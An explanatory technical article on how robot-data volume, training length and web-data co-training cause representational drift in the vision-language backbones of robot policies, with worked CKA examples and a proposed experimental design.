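# How robot-data volume and training length change the vision-language backbone of robot policies

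## What a robot policy inherits from a vision-language model, and what counts as drift

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network, pretrained on images and text from the web, that produces text about the images it is given. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a VLM. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the spoon in the bin" and outputs movements for the robot. The term VLA dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google model. The approach is attractive because robot data is scarce. Kadam and Parsa (2026) note in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, that robot learning has traditionally relied on datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than the web. Even π0, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, learned from only about 10,000 hours of robot data. Its builders rely on the VLM for the rest of what the policy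 needs to know, such as what a spoon looks like and what "in" means.

A VLA inherits its backbone, a vision encoder and a language model, from a VLM. Robot training changes the backbone's weights and therefore its hidden features, the internal vectors it computes for a given picture and sentence. Representational drift is the difference between these features and the pretrained VLM's on the same inputs. How much web knowledge survives robot training is unsettled. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence thin.

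### One training sample, from camera to gradient

Suppose a person steers a robot arm to drop a spoon into a bin, and the robot records the demonstration. One training sample from this recording contains the instruction, the camera images at one instant, the movements that came next, and usually the robot's joint readings. The vision encoder cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. An embedding table turns the words into vectors. These vectors pass together through the layers of the language model, where attention lets each position use information from the others.

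The target is an action chunk $a_{1:H}$, meaning the next $H$ actions, each a list of $d$ numbers. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe two common ways of getting from features to such a chunk. One is to sort each number into a bin and give each bin a token in the language model's vocabulary. A chunk then becomes $H \cdot d$ tokens (350 for fifty steps of a seven-dimensional action), unless a tokenizer such as FAST compresses it first. The VLA predicts these tokens in sequence, exactly as a VLM predicts words, with the loss

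$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j M_j \log p_\theta(y_{j+1} \mid x_{1:j}).$$

The mask $M_j$ is 1 where the next token counts toward the loss and 0 elsewhere. On an ordinary robot sample, only the action tokens count.

Token-by-token prediction is slow. π0-FAST, the version of π0 that works this way, needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of motion. Many VLAs therefore add an action expert, a new module that reads the backbone's features and outputs continuous actions. The expert in π0 learns by flow matching. In training, the recorded chunk is blended with random noise $\omega$ to get $\tau a_{1:H} + (1-\tau)\omega$, and the expert learns to predict the difference $\omega - a_{1:H}$ under a squared-error loss. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and uses the predicted differences to recover a clean chunk.

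Both losses send gradients into the inherited weights. The loss on action tokens sends them through the language model's output layer, as a loss on text would. An action expert's loss sends them through the attention connections by which the expert reads the backbone. Because the expert starts from random weights, its early gradients reflect its own untrained state as much as any fault in the backbone. (Driess and colleagues block these gradients as part of their training recipe.) Since the backbone uses the same weights for every input, an update that improves the robot's grip on a spoon also very slightly changes the features of unrelated images, such as a street photograph.

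Freezing the backbone would prevent drift. Driess and colleagues tried it and report 0% performance, which they attribute to the lack of robot data in VLM pretraining. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues note in *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) that some groups train only a light action module on a frozen VLM, but this limits how far the features can adapt to control. At least part of the drift is therefore adaptation that a good policy needs, so a large measured change is not by itself evidence of damage.

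### Why robot data pulls the features away

Developers often pool recordings from robots with different bodies, cameras and action formats into a cross-embodiment mixture. The best-known public one, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot. According to *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), however, visual and textual diversity within its sub-datasets is much lower than in the datasets used to pretrain vision models and VLMs, largely because a laboratory cannot easily change the scene or the viewpoint between episodes. A few tables seen from a few fixed cameras make up much of the data. Features that distinguish a kitchen from a motorway do not help lower the action loss on this data, so the training does nothing to preserve them.

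The language is even less varied. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of instructions in the robot datasets it covers are unique and fewer than 1% contain a negation. Each episode normally has one instruction for all its timesteps, even though the arm's movements change throughout, so the instruction may serve as little more than a task label, as *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) argues. Often the image alone is enough to identify the task. If a scene appears in the data with only one or two tasks, a policy can imitate the demonstrations well without using the instruction, a shortcut that *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) examines in detail. Driess and colleagues show π0 failing in this way when it is told to put a spoon in the bin and picks up a piece of trash instead.

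Robot samples also contain text only in the input, whereas web samples pair a picture with a caption or answer that the model must produce. Because the loss mask is zero on every word in a robot sample, the training loss doesn't increase if the model can no longer describe the scene.

The form of the action targets also adds to drift. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute forgetting to the mismatch between web pretraining data and robot data. Before any robot training, the VLM Gemma-3-12B-IT already gave far lower probability to actions in arbitrary tokens than to actions written out in words. When they rewrote the actions as sentences and trained only small low-rank additions to the weights, the model kept over 85% of its original performance on visual question answering. That figure alone doesn't show how much the wording and the small updates each contributed.

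If a VLM loses knowledge because of what the robot data contains, knowledge that robots use should last longer than knowledge they don't. In *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025), OpenVLA, an open VLA trained on Open X-Embodiment data, scores well below its base VLM on traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols, but about the same on color, which helps in identifying objects. This result fits the explanation but comes from a single pair of models, and the explanation remains a hypothesis until someone adds traffic signs to the robot data and repeats the test.

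### Three events that share the name "forgetting"

Papers use "forgetting" to mean three things: the model's hidden features change (drift), a probe can no longer recover some information from those features, or the model stops giving correct answers in text. A probe is a small classifier trained on frozen features to test what information they contain. The three kinds of forgetting often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

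A toy example shows how they differ. The inputs are photographs of a red mug, a blue mug, a red bowl and a blue bowl. One layer of a VLM has two features. The shape feature is +10 for mugs and −10 for bowls, and the color feature is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Training then changes the model in one of three ways.

- Shape shrinks to ±1 and color grows to ±10, while the next layer rescales both to compensate. The features have changed a great deal: centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1, drops to 0.02. A new probe still reads shape and color perfectly, and every text answer is the same as before.
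- Color goes to zero and shape stays put. CKA remains at 0.99995, because the score depends mostly on the large feature, but no probe on this layer can recover color. The model may still answer "red" if the position that writes the answer picked up the color from the image at an earlier layer.
- The features do not move at all, but the output layer now adds a large constant to the score of every action token. Asked about the mug, the model emits a string of action tokens. CKA is 1 and the probes work as well as ever.

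Although drift doesn't always remove readable information, any loss of readable information involves some drift, because unchanged features keep all their information. This drift may be too small to notice in an average score.

Trained robot policies show a similar gap between what probes find and what the model can put into words. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, probed seven VLAs and their base VLMs for twelve properties of household objects, including mass, material and category. After robot pretraining, the probes did worse on 11 of the 12 properties at the object's name in the instruction, but the declines were modest (fragility, one of the largest, lost 0.10 in accuracy), and at the image positions the probes improved by 0.02 on average. Two of those VLA families, π0-FAST and π0.5 (a successor of π0), start from the VLM PaliGemma but do far worse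 than it when they have to answer in words. On the question-answering benchmark VQAv2, Aissi and colleagues measured 53.8 for PaliGemma, 9.9 for π0-FAST and 8.2 for π0.5.

The two studies are not fully comparable. Xu probed robot-pretrained checkpoints, while Aissi and colleagues tested checkpoints that solve 70 to 96% of tasks on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, which suggests they were tuned further on those tasks. Both studies also compare finished models. The VLM and the VLA therefore differ in data volume, training length and web data, and neither comparison shows which of these differences caused the change.

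A VLA that fails a benchmark may still have the knowledge needed to answer it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposed that such drops in score often reflect lost alignment with a task rather than lost knowledge. *ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that a VLA trained on robot data alone scored 0 on all six text benchmarks tried, and that adding templated reasoning sentences to the robot data brought the scores above zero. It calls this "spurious forgetting" too, but the experiment is weak evidence that the knowledge survived. The reasoning sentences were part of a separate training run from the start, so they may have prevented a loss that the robot-only model really did suffer. Aissi and colleagues raise π0.5 to 48.7 on VQAv2 by blending it with the original VLM, but this doesn't establish that π0.5 kept the knowledge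 either, because the original weights can supply the answers.

Firmer evidence comes from language models rather than robot policies. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a transformer two sets of invented biographies, then trained it on new ones whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then declined slowly and permanently. The early collapse came from a shift that moved all the old representations in the same direction and left their relative positions nearly unchanged; removing that shift eliminated the collapse. The later decline came from separate changes specific to individual facts. Robot training also concentrates its targets, in a small set of action tokens, so a VLA could plausibly go through the same early collapse, though no one has yet shown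 the full sequence in a robot policy.

### Two stages at which drift can occur

Most VLAs train on robot data in two stages. Robot pretraining covers many robots and tasks, and task fine-tuning then covers the narrower set of tasks the robot will perform. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) labels the pretrained VLM C0, the robot-pretrained VLA C1 and the task-tuned VLA C2. Across these checkpoints, text features changed most in π0.5, while in OpenVLA mainly the visual and combined features changed.

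Many papers begin at C1. *SGMR* (2026) compares features after 30,000 steps of fine-tuning with those of the pretrained π0.5, and *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) follows π0 from the pretrained VLA over the same number of steps. These comparisons exclude any changes that robot pretraining had already made to the backbone. "Forgetting" can also have a different meaning in these papers. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), it means lower success on robot tasks learned earlier, and a few steps of fine-tuning can restore that success.

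A study's starting point can determine whether it detects the damage. OpenVLA, which was trained on robot data alone, scores zero on all 13 text benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues list, so its answers had already failed by C1. The robot-pretrained model in *PriorVLA* (2026) still answered every test question coherently at C1, and its replies became unreadable only after full task fine-tuning. The first stage matters most for studying the effect of data volume, because its datasets have grown from thousands of hours to tens of thousands.

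### Web data as a counterweight

The usual protection is co-training, which means training on robot trajectories and web-style image-text data in the same run. The web-data share $p$ is the fraction of training samples that are image-text data. If the loss is an average over samples, the model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{robot}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{web}}.$$

One reason to expect a constant $p$ to remain sufficient is that the web loss rises as the features move away from what text answers require, so its gradient pulls them back more strongly. But this gradient depends only on answers to the kinds of questions in the web samples. Features can still drift in ways that affect other kinds of questions, or in ways that leave the answers correct, as in the first toy case.

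Results at single values of $p$ conflict. With three robot samples to each image-text sample ($p = 0.25$), Zhou and colleagues saw the smallest loss of text skills among their three data recipes, though robot success fell sharply. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), robot-only training lowered the VLM Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a visual question-answering test, from 88.87% to 0.04%, and an even mixture ($p = 0.5$) did not prevent the degradation. Both experiments changed the data mixture, and neither tested the effect of enlarging the robot dataset while keeping the mixture fixed.

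The effect of a fixed web-data share $p$ depends on whether training lengthens as robot data grows. If robot data grows tenfold and training lengthens to match, the model sees ten times as many web samples, most of them repeats if the pool is the size of the 54,000 image-text pairs that Zhou and colleagues used. If the number of steps stays the same, the model sees each trajectory less often and the web data as often as before. It remains unclear how drift grows with the volume of robot data and the number of training steps, and whether a web-data share that is enough to contain drift at 1,000 hours of robot data is still enough at 20,000. No published study is known to vary volume, training length and web-data share together. Kadam and Parsa cite LingBot-VLA, a VLA whose downstream performance improved steadily as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, but that result doesn't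 show how the backbone changed.

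## Separating robot-data volume from training length and web-data share

Suppose a VLA trained on 20,000 hours of robot data has drifted further from its VLM than one trained on 3,000 hours. The extra data may be responsible, but the 20,000-hour policy has probably also trained for longer, perhaps on more kinds of robot or with a different share of web data. Any of these differences could change the backbone. Separating their effects requires runs that differ in only one respect. Data volume can't be entirely isolated this way, because adding data changes either the number of updates or how often the model sees each sample.

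### Data, steps and passes

Besides the web-data share $p$, three quantities describe a co-training run. Unique robot data, $N$, is the number of distinct robot samples in the dataset. Optimizer steps, $S$, are the updates to the weights, each computed from a batch of $b$ samples. Passes, $R$, are the average number of times the run draws each robot sample, and they follow from the rest:

$$R = \frac{b\,S\,(1-p)}{N}.$$

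A hypothetical run with a batch size of 256 and 100,000 steps draws 25.6 million samples. At $p$ = 10%, 2.56 million are image-text samples and 23.04 million are robot samples. If the robot dataset holds 3,000 hours and the loader takes one sample per second of recording, the dataset contains 10.8 million samples and the run makes 2.1 passes over it. With a dataset of 20,000 hours, or 72 million samples, the same run makes only 0.32 passes, and at least two thirds of the dataset goes unused.

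Training on the larger dataset for 2.1 passes as well would take about 667,000 steps. The backbone would get 6.7 times as many updates as in the short run and train on 17 million web samples instead of 2.56 million.

Researchers can test the effect of more robot data in two ways. They can fix the number of training steps, which tests whether new trajectories change the backbone more than repeated ones do. Or they can fix the number of passes over the data, so that a larger dataset also means longer training. The second approach is closer to practice, but it can't show whether the data or the extra updates caused a change.

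This problem already affects studies of robot success. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four policies to put a ball in a basket with a low-cost arm, using the same number of training steps for every dataset size. As the demonstrations for π0.5 rose from 12 to 200, the number of passes over the data fell from 31 to 1.9. Success rose until 25 demonstrations and then stayed near 70%. Cowling does not conclude that more data had stopped helping, since the larger datasets may have needed longer training. Forgetting can't explain the plateau, because the VLM was frozen. A drift study with a fixed number of steps would face the same ambiguity. Low drift at 20,000 hours could mean that varied data changes the backbone little, or that training ended before the features had finished changing.

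Fixing the number of passes instead confounds data volume with the number of updates, because more data then means more updates. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, the LingBot-VLA paper, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run task fine-tuning for 20 passes regardless of the number of demonstrations. A policy tuned on 130 demonstrations of a task therefore gets about 1.6 times as many updates as one tuned on 80, if the demonstrations are of similar length.

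A repeated sample is also worth less than a new one. *Mind to Hand* (2025), which introduces a VLA called Lumo-1, borrows a formula from language modeling to describe by how much. It replaces the amount of data in an ordinary scaling law with an effective amount

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^{*}}\right),$$

where $U$ is the unique data, $r$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant. The first pass counts in full. Early repeats count almost as much, later ones hardly at all, and the total never exceeds $U(1+R^{*})$. With unique data held fixed and repetitions growing, predictions from this law closely matched the measured validation loss on robot actions. The law doesn't carry over to drift, though. An update that no longer improves validation loss still changes the weights, so a law of forgetting needs its own measurements.

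Step and pass counts can be compared between papers only if they count the same things. Cowling counts every frame of a recording as a sample. At 30 frames per second, 20,000 hours then contain 2.16 billion samples, and the invented run makes 0.01 passes instead of 0.32 for the same amount of training. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the number of passes means little without the sampling rate. Step counts can also include steps that don't change the VLM. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues train for 40,000 steps with the VLM frozen, so only the following 200,000 steps, which can change all weights, can cause drift.

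### Two meanings of "fixed ratio"

Keeping the ratio of web to robot data fixed can mean two things, one of which is fixing web data's share of each batch, $p$. At $p$ = 10%, a batch of 256 contains about 26 image-text samples on average, regardless of the robot dataset's size.

The other is a fixed rule for drawing samples, usually in proportion to dataset size. Under proportional sampling, ten million web samples make up 50% of the mixture when combined with ten million robot samples, but only 9% when combined with a hundred million. In the invented example, the same web pool would supply 48% of the training samples at 3,000 hours and 12% at 20,000, a drop of three quarters even though no web data was removed. If drift rises under such a rule, the experiment cannot show whether the cause is the growth in robot data or the smaller share of web data.

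Holding the web-data share $p$ constant does not fix how strongly web data influences training, because developers can also weight the losses. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report on a VLA from Xiaomi, describes sampling web and robot data at 1:9 and multiplying the text loss by 0.1. Training code also differs in how it averages the text loss. If it averages over the whole batch, doubling $p$ doubles the weight of that loss. If it averages over the text samples alone, doubling $p$ only makes the gradient less noisy. Experimenters who vary $p$ should record which averaging method the code uses.

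Raising $p$ at a fixed number of steps also reduces the number of robot samples. In the invented run, going from $p$ = 0 to $p$ = 50% halves them, from 25.6 to 12.8 million. Lower drift at $p$ = 50% could then come from the web data or from less robot training. Comparing checkpoints that have seen equal numbers of robot samples avoids this ambiguity. A run with no web data reaches 23.04 million robot samples at step 90,000, so a checkpoint saved there can be compared fairly with the 100,000-step run at $p$ = 10%.

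### What the large scaling studies varied

Xiaomi's study comes close to isolating the effect of data volume. The team pretrained a five-billion-parameter model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 20,000 hours of recordings, all made by people with handheld grippers, so the number of robot types did not change. The recipe also fixes the share of web data in each batch. But training length varied. On the 12.5% and 25% subsets, the error on held-out actions fell and then rose, a sign of overfitting, and the team stopped those runs early. On the larger subsets, the error was still falling.

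All four models then had the same second stage of training on robot data. Success on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms was 53% for the model pretrained on the smallest subset, 69% with half the data and 75% with all of it, compared with 26% without any action pretraining. This is good evidence that the additional recordings help the policy, but a poor basis for a claim about drift, since a backbone that changed little after 2,500 hours might have done so because training stopped early.

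LingBot-VLA's sweep covers nearly the same range, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, but the full dataset comes from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Wu and colleagues measured success and partial progress on 25 tasks with three of those robots. Both measures were still rising at 20,000 hours, and the trend was broadly similar on each robot. They do not give the number of training steps for these runs, and they describe the sweep as varying both volume and diversity. The training objective has no text loss, so the web share appears to be zero. That would make these checkpoints a good place to look for drift, but a version of the model is also trained to match its features to those of a depth-estimation model, and this extra loss would change the backbone for reasons unrelated to the amount of robot data.

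Neither sweep isolates the effect of adding new kinds of robot. Wang and colleagues tested this with four cumulative mixtures, starting with selected parts of Open X-Embodiment, then adding real recordings from other robots, then simulated recordings, and finally recordings with actions expressed as joint positions. After pretraining on each mixture, they fine-tuned the model on two simulated benchmarks. On RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, average success was 45.1% without robot pretraining and 54.7% with Open X-Embodiment alone. It fell to 48.8% with the other real robots added and was 50.0% with the full mixture. LIBERO, the other benchmark, showed the same pattern with smaller losses.

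Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to destructive interference between robots, but dilution could also explain it. Their schedule of 240,000 steps at batch 256 draws 61 million samples, about a third of the 180 million in the full mixture. If every mixture had the same schedule, each addition also reduced how often the model saw the Open X-Embodiment data, which had helped most. Training on the full mixture for enough steps to restore that exposure would distinguish the two explanations.

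Adding robot types can also help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that finds controlled scaling studies in robotics still rare, cites an experiment in which training on additional computer-generated robot bodies improved transfer to unseen robots substantially more than adding data for a fixed set of bodies. Because the number of robot types can improve or worsen results, a study of data volume has to keep it constant.

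The tightest control comes from *EgoStudy* (2026), which examines whether first-person recordings of people help robots learn. It increased the pool of human recordings from 1% to 100% while keeping the robot data, sampling probabilities and optimization budget the same. A similar sweep over robot data would hold $p$ and $S$ fixed, but not the number of passes over the data. In *EgoStudy*, the model sees each human sample a hundredth as often with the full pool as with 1% of it.

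The LingBot-VLA, Xiaomi and Wang studies measure action error, task success or both, but none measures how the backbone changed. Wang and colleagues do provide indirect evidence. In one condition, they fine-tuned each model on LIBERO with the VLM frozen, so the policy had to use the features left by robot pretraining. Success fell from 77.3% with Open X-Embodiment alone to 75.1% with the full mixture. But the fine-tuned policy also inherited the pretrained action expert, so the scores don't show whether the VLM's features or the action expert had become less useful.

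*Mind to Hand* gives direct evidence that a model's answers change, though at a single data volume. On EmbSpatial, a test of spatial understanding, the Lumo-1 model scored 75.60 before co-training on a cross-embodiment mixture and 71.68 after it. It also followed unfamiliar instructions less well, which the paper attributes to extensive action training with heavily reduced web data. Shi and colleagues compute CKA between training stages, on everyday photographs and robot scenes, but do not vary the amount of data. Computing CKA for the checkpoints of a data sweep would supply the measurement that the scaling studies lack.

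### A minimal grid of runs

The smallest useful design tests every combination of two data volumes and two training lengths, both with and without web data. The grid below continues the invented example, with a batch size of 256 and one robot sample per second.

| Run | Unique robot data | Steps | Passes at $p$ = 10% | Passes at $p$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, short | 3,000 hours | 100,000 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
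| Large, short | 20,000 hours | 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Small, long | 3,000 hours | 667,000 | 14 | 16 |
| Large, long | 20,000 hours | 667,000 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The two short runs show the effect of more data at equal steps, and the two small-data runs show the effect of longer training on the same data. Comparing the small, short run with the large, long one shows the effect of more data at an equal number of passes over the dataset. If drift depends only on the number of updates, runs of the same length will drift equally. If varied data changes the features more, the larger dataset will produce more drift at both lengths.

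The runs without web data are needed to interpret the others. Suppose drift at $p$ = 10% is no greater in the large, long run than in the small, short one. Only if drift increased between the same two conditions without web data is this evidence that a constant share of web data limits drift. Otherwise, there was no increase for the web data to prevent.

Xiaomi's results suggest that the long run on the small robot dataset will overfit. Stopping it early would make training length vary with data volume again, which the grid is designed to prevent, so the experimenter should let it finish and save an extra checkpoint where the validation error is lowest. Every comparison should use the same test images and sentences, and checkpoints from the end of robot pretraining, before any task fine-tuning.

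Many recipes lower the learning rate along a cosine curve that reaches zero at the last step. With this schedule, a checkpoint saved at step 100,000 of a 667,000-step run can't replace a separate 100,000-step run, because their learning rates differ. At that step, the long run's rate is still at 95% of its peak, and its rates summed up to that point are about twice those of the completed short run. *Mind to Hand* avoids this problem by holding the rate constant and then lowering it separately for each checkpoint. In the grid, a branch leaves each long run at step 80,000 and lowers the rate over the next 20,000 steps, so four long runs with one branch each supply all eight conditions.

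The peak learning rate, batch size and backbone should be the same in every run. The learning rate should also be tested separately because it can matter more than the data. When Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 through small low-rank additions to its weights, a tenfold higher rate raised success from 0 to 5 out of 10 on the same demonstrations. One more short run at half the peak rate would show how sensitive drift is to the rate. If halving the rate changes drift more than a nearly sevenfold increase in data does, we can learn little about the effect of data volume by comparing papers that used different rates. Backbone size matters for a similar reason. *Physical AI* cites the company Generalist AI, which reports that models of roughly a billion parameters stopped improving with more data, while models of seven billion or more kept improving.

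The 3,000 hours should be a random sample of the 20,000, with each robot type keeping its share, because selecting the best recordings would change the result. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained two VLAs on half of a dataset, chosen either at random or by how steadily each demonstration progressed toward its goal. With the same amount of data and number of updates, the half chosen for steady progress gave success rates 1.08 and 5.75 points higher.

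It also matters whether a subset is drawn by episode or by environment. Randomly drawing episodes keeps most of the rooms and objects but shows each less often, whereas drawing whole environments removes some of them. *Physical AI* cites a study of single tasks in which generalization improved with the number of environments and objects, but more demonstrations in the same environments stopped helping beyond a threshold. Drawing episodes is the better way to test volume because it changes diversity less.

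**Robot types.** An additional short run uses 3,000 hours of data from a single kind of robot. Comparing it with the run on 3,000 hours from the full range of robots shows how robot variety affects drift when data volume is constant.

Results can vary widely between random seeds. Four SmolVLA models that Cowling trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 trials. Part of that spread is testing noise, since the same checkpoint tested twice differed by 2 successes in 10 on average. Drift measurements avoid this noise because a checkpoint computes the same features for the same images every time, apart from rounding, so any spread in drift between seeds comes from training. Three seeds for each of the short runs with web data would give a first estimate of that spread. A difference between robot-data volumes should clearly exceed it before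 anyone attributes the difference to the data.

The whole plan takes about as much compute as 33 short runs, and the long runs account for most of it. A laboratory with less computing power could divide both hours and steps by ten, which keeps the number of passes over the data in each run the same, but it would have to assume that results between 300 and 2,000 hours also hold between 3,000 and 20,000. Two volumes are enough to detect a difference in drift but too few to show how drift changes with volume, so predicting it at larger volumes requires at least one dataset size in between.

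## Comparing hidden features with those of the original model

Each run in the grid produces a series of checkpoints, and comparing their drift requires one number per checkpoint. The usual choice is 1 − CKA, using the linear form of CKA that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) popularized. CKA is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way, and close to 0 when the two arrangements are unrelated.

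### From a set of inputs to a drift curve

The measurement has five steps.

1. Choose $N$ inputs, each an image with a sentence, that occur in no run's training data. Use the same inputs for every checkpoint.
2. Run them through the original VLM and each checkpoint, and record the hidden features after every layer. Most VLAs inherit the VLM's layers one for one, so layer 12 of a checkpoint corresponds to layer 12 of the VLM.
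3. At each layer, average the features of each input over its image positions and, separately, over its text positions. Stacking the $N$ averages of one kind gives a matrix with one row per input.
4. Center each column of the matrix by subtracting its mean over the $N$ inputs.
5. Compute CKA between the VLM's matrix $X$ and the checkpoint's matrix $Y$ at every layer. Plot 1 − CKA by layer for each checkpoint, and by training step for each layer.

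The formula is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to read it. Each model yields an $N \times N$ table of dot products, which shows how similar its features are for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It is high if inputs that had similar features in the VLM still have similar features after robot training.

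The comparison has to use recorded robot inputs so that every checkpoint processes the same scenes. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies VLAs that learn tasks one after another, points out that if each checkpoint controls the robot itself, the checkpoints see different scenes after only a few frames. Their features would then differ even if the weights had barely changed.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) shows one way to measure change over training steps. It saves a checkpoint of a small language model after every epoch of fine-tuning and computes the checkpoint's CKA with the pretrained model. In a robot run of 100,000 steps, checkpoints at steps 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 would be more informative than evenly spaced ones, because the untrained action expert may change the backbone quickly at the start.

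### A worked example with four inputs

Suppose a layer has two features and the centered values for four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Then $X^{\top}X$ has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$.

If training rotates all four points by the same angle, the distances between them stay the same and CKA is 1. If training erases the second feature, $Y$ is the single column (1, −1, 0, 0). The numerator is $2^2 = 4$ and the denominator is $2.83 \times 2 = 5.66$, so CKA is 0.71.

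In the earlier example with mugs and bowls, one feature was ten times larger than the other. The same proportion here gives the points (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Erasing the second feature gives $40{,}000/(200.01 \times 200) = 0.99995$, the same value as in that example.

| Original features | Change during training | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal size | Rotation | 1 |
| Equal size | Second feature erased | 0.71 |
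| First feature 10 times larger | Second feature erased | 0.99995 |
| First feature 10 times larger | First feature erased | 0.01 |

The second feature distinguishes the last two inputs equally well in every row. But CKA squares variances, so a feature with 1% of the variance has almost no effect on the score. If one feature has 90% of the variance and the other has 10%, losing the smaller one still leaves CKA at 0.994. A high CKA is therefore poor evidence that the model has kept a particular skill, and testing for the skill directly requires a probe.

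CKA also misses some changes that can affect the model's output. A language model's output layer projects features onto fixed directions, so if training rotates the last layer's features but leaves the output layer unchanged, the text answers change while CKA stays at 1. CKA also centers the features, which removes any shift that is the same for all inputs. Palit and colleagues traced the early collapse of recall in their language model to such a shift. If robot training caused the same collapse in a VLM, CKA could barely change.

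Comparing the vectors directly would catch both. This works here because a checkpoint starts from the VLM's own weights and therefore the same coordinates. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, run a frozen copy of the VLM beside the policy and compute the mean squared difference between their hidden states at every layer, over all image and text positions. They use this difference as a penalty during training, but an experimenter could record it without penalizing it. The difference rises even when later layers fully compensate for a rotation, so it can overstate the change, while CKA can understate it. Plotting both measures takes little extra work because they use the same stored features.

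### VLA-Trace: two policies at three stages

In VLA-Trace, Shi and colleagues measure drift in π0.5 and OpenVLA across three stages, labeled C0, C1 and C2. The π0.5 sequence starts from PaliGemma, and the OpenVLA sequence starts from the VLM Prismatic. Both end with a policy fine-tuned on LIBERO. At each layer, they average features separately over the image positions, the text positions, and all positions. They then compute CKA between matching layers of two checkpoints and average the result over layers.

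Shi and colleagues compare features on LIBERO scenes, placing each instruction in a neutral sentence that begins "A photo of a robot". As described earlier, text features change most in π0.5, while vision and joint features change most in OpenVLA, whose text features stay largely intact. They base their conclusions on such contrasts rather than on the size of the CKA values, which depends on the dataset, the pooling and the pair of checkpoints.

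A separate measurement also uses COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Here $X$ contains a checkpoint's image features and $Y$ its text features, so CKA measures how similarly the model arranges pictures and their captions. In π0.5, this alignment is spread over the middle layers and varies a lot between checkpoints and datasets. In OpenVLA, it is smoother but often weaker in the middle layers, and it often peaks near the first or last layers. These curves show that robot training reorganizes the relation between images and text, but they don't measure drift on web images, because the alignment can stay the same while both sets of features change.

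Three checkpoints are not enough to estimate a rate of drift. Between C0 and C1, the amount of robot data and the number of updates both go from zero to their final values, with no measurements in between. A drift of 0.3 at C1 could have built up steadily, or the features could have moved that far in the first 5% of training and then stopped. A run ten times as long would likely drift further in the first case but not in the second. C2 adds another point, but the training from C1 to C2 uses different data and has a different purpose, so the point doesn't lie on the same curve. The distances between checkpoints also can't be summed to get the total drift, because features that move away from the VLM during robot pretraining can move partly back during fine-tuning.

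π0.5 and OpenVLA also differ in too many other ways to conclude that π0.5's training recipe disrupts language features more and OpenVLA's disrupts vision features more. PaliGemma, π0.5's backbone, has 18 language-model layers and lets image and text positions attend to each other in both directions. OpenVLA has 32 layers and uses causal attention, so each position receives information only from earlier ones. Because the image comes before the instruction, π0.5's vision features can contain information about the instruction but OpenVLA's can't, so the two sets of features aren't quite equivalent.

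The policies also differ in their robot training data and in how they produce actions, and only π0.5's training mixture included web data. A given CKA value may also mean something different in a wide model than in a narrow one. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found that layers of separately trained networks become more similar as the networks get wider, with CKA approaching 1. Testing whether any one factor matters would require training the same VLM twice with only that factor changed.

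The same study shows that a large change in features is weak evidence of how the policy uses them. Shi and colleagues blocked attention between parts of the fine-tuned π0.5 and measured success on LIBERO, which was 96.9% without blocking. Hiding the instruction's words from the action expert while it generated actions lowered success by only 1.3 points. Blocking the exchange between image and text positions in the backbone lowered it by 56.9 points. The policy evidently uses the instruction mostly inside the backbone, before the action expert begins. CKA on the text features could not have shown this, because it measures how the features are arranged and not where their information goes.

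### Which layers change

VLA-Trace averages drift over layers, so its result doesn't show which layers changed. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) compare OpenVLA layer by layer with OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs continuous actions instead of action tokens. They fed both models the same 50 images from each of LIBERO's four task suites. At each layer, they averaged each model's features over the images and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages, rather than CKA.

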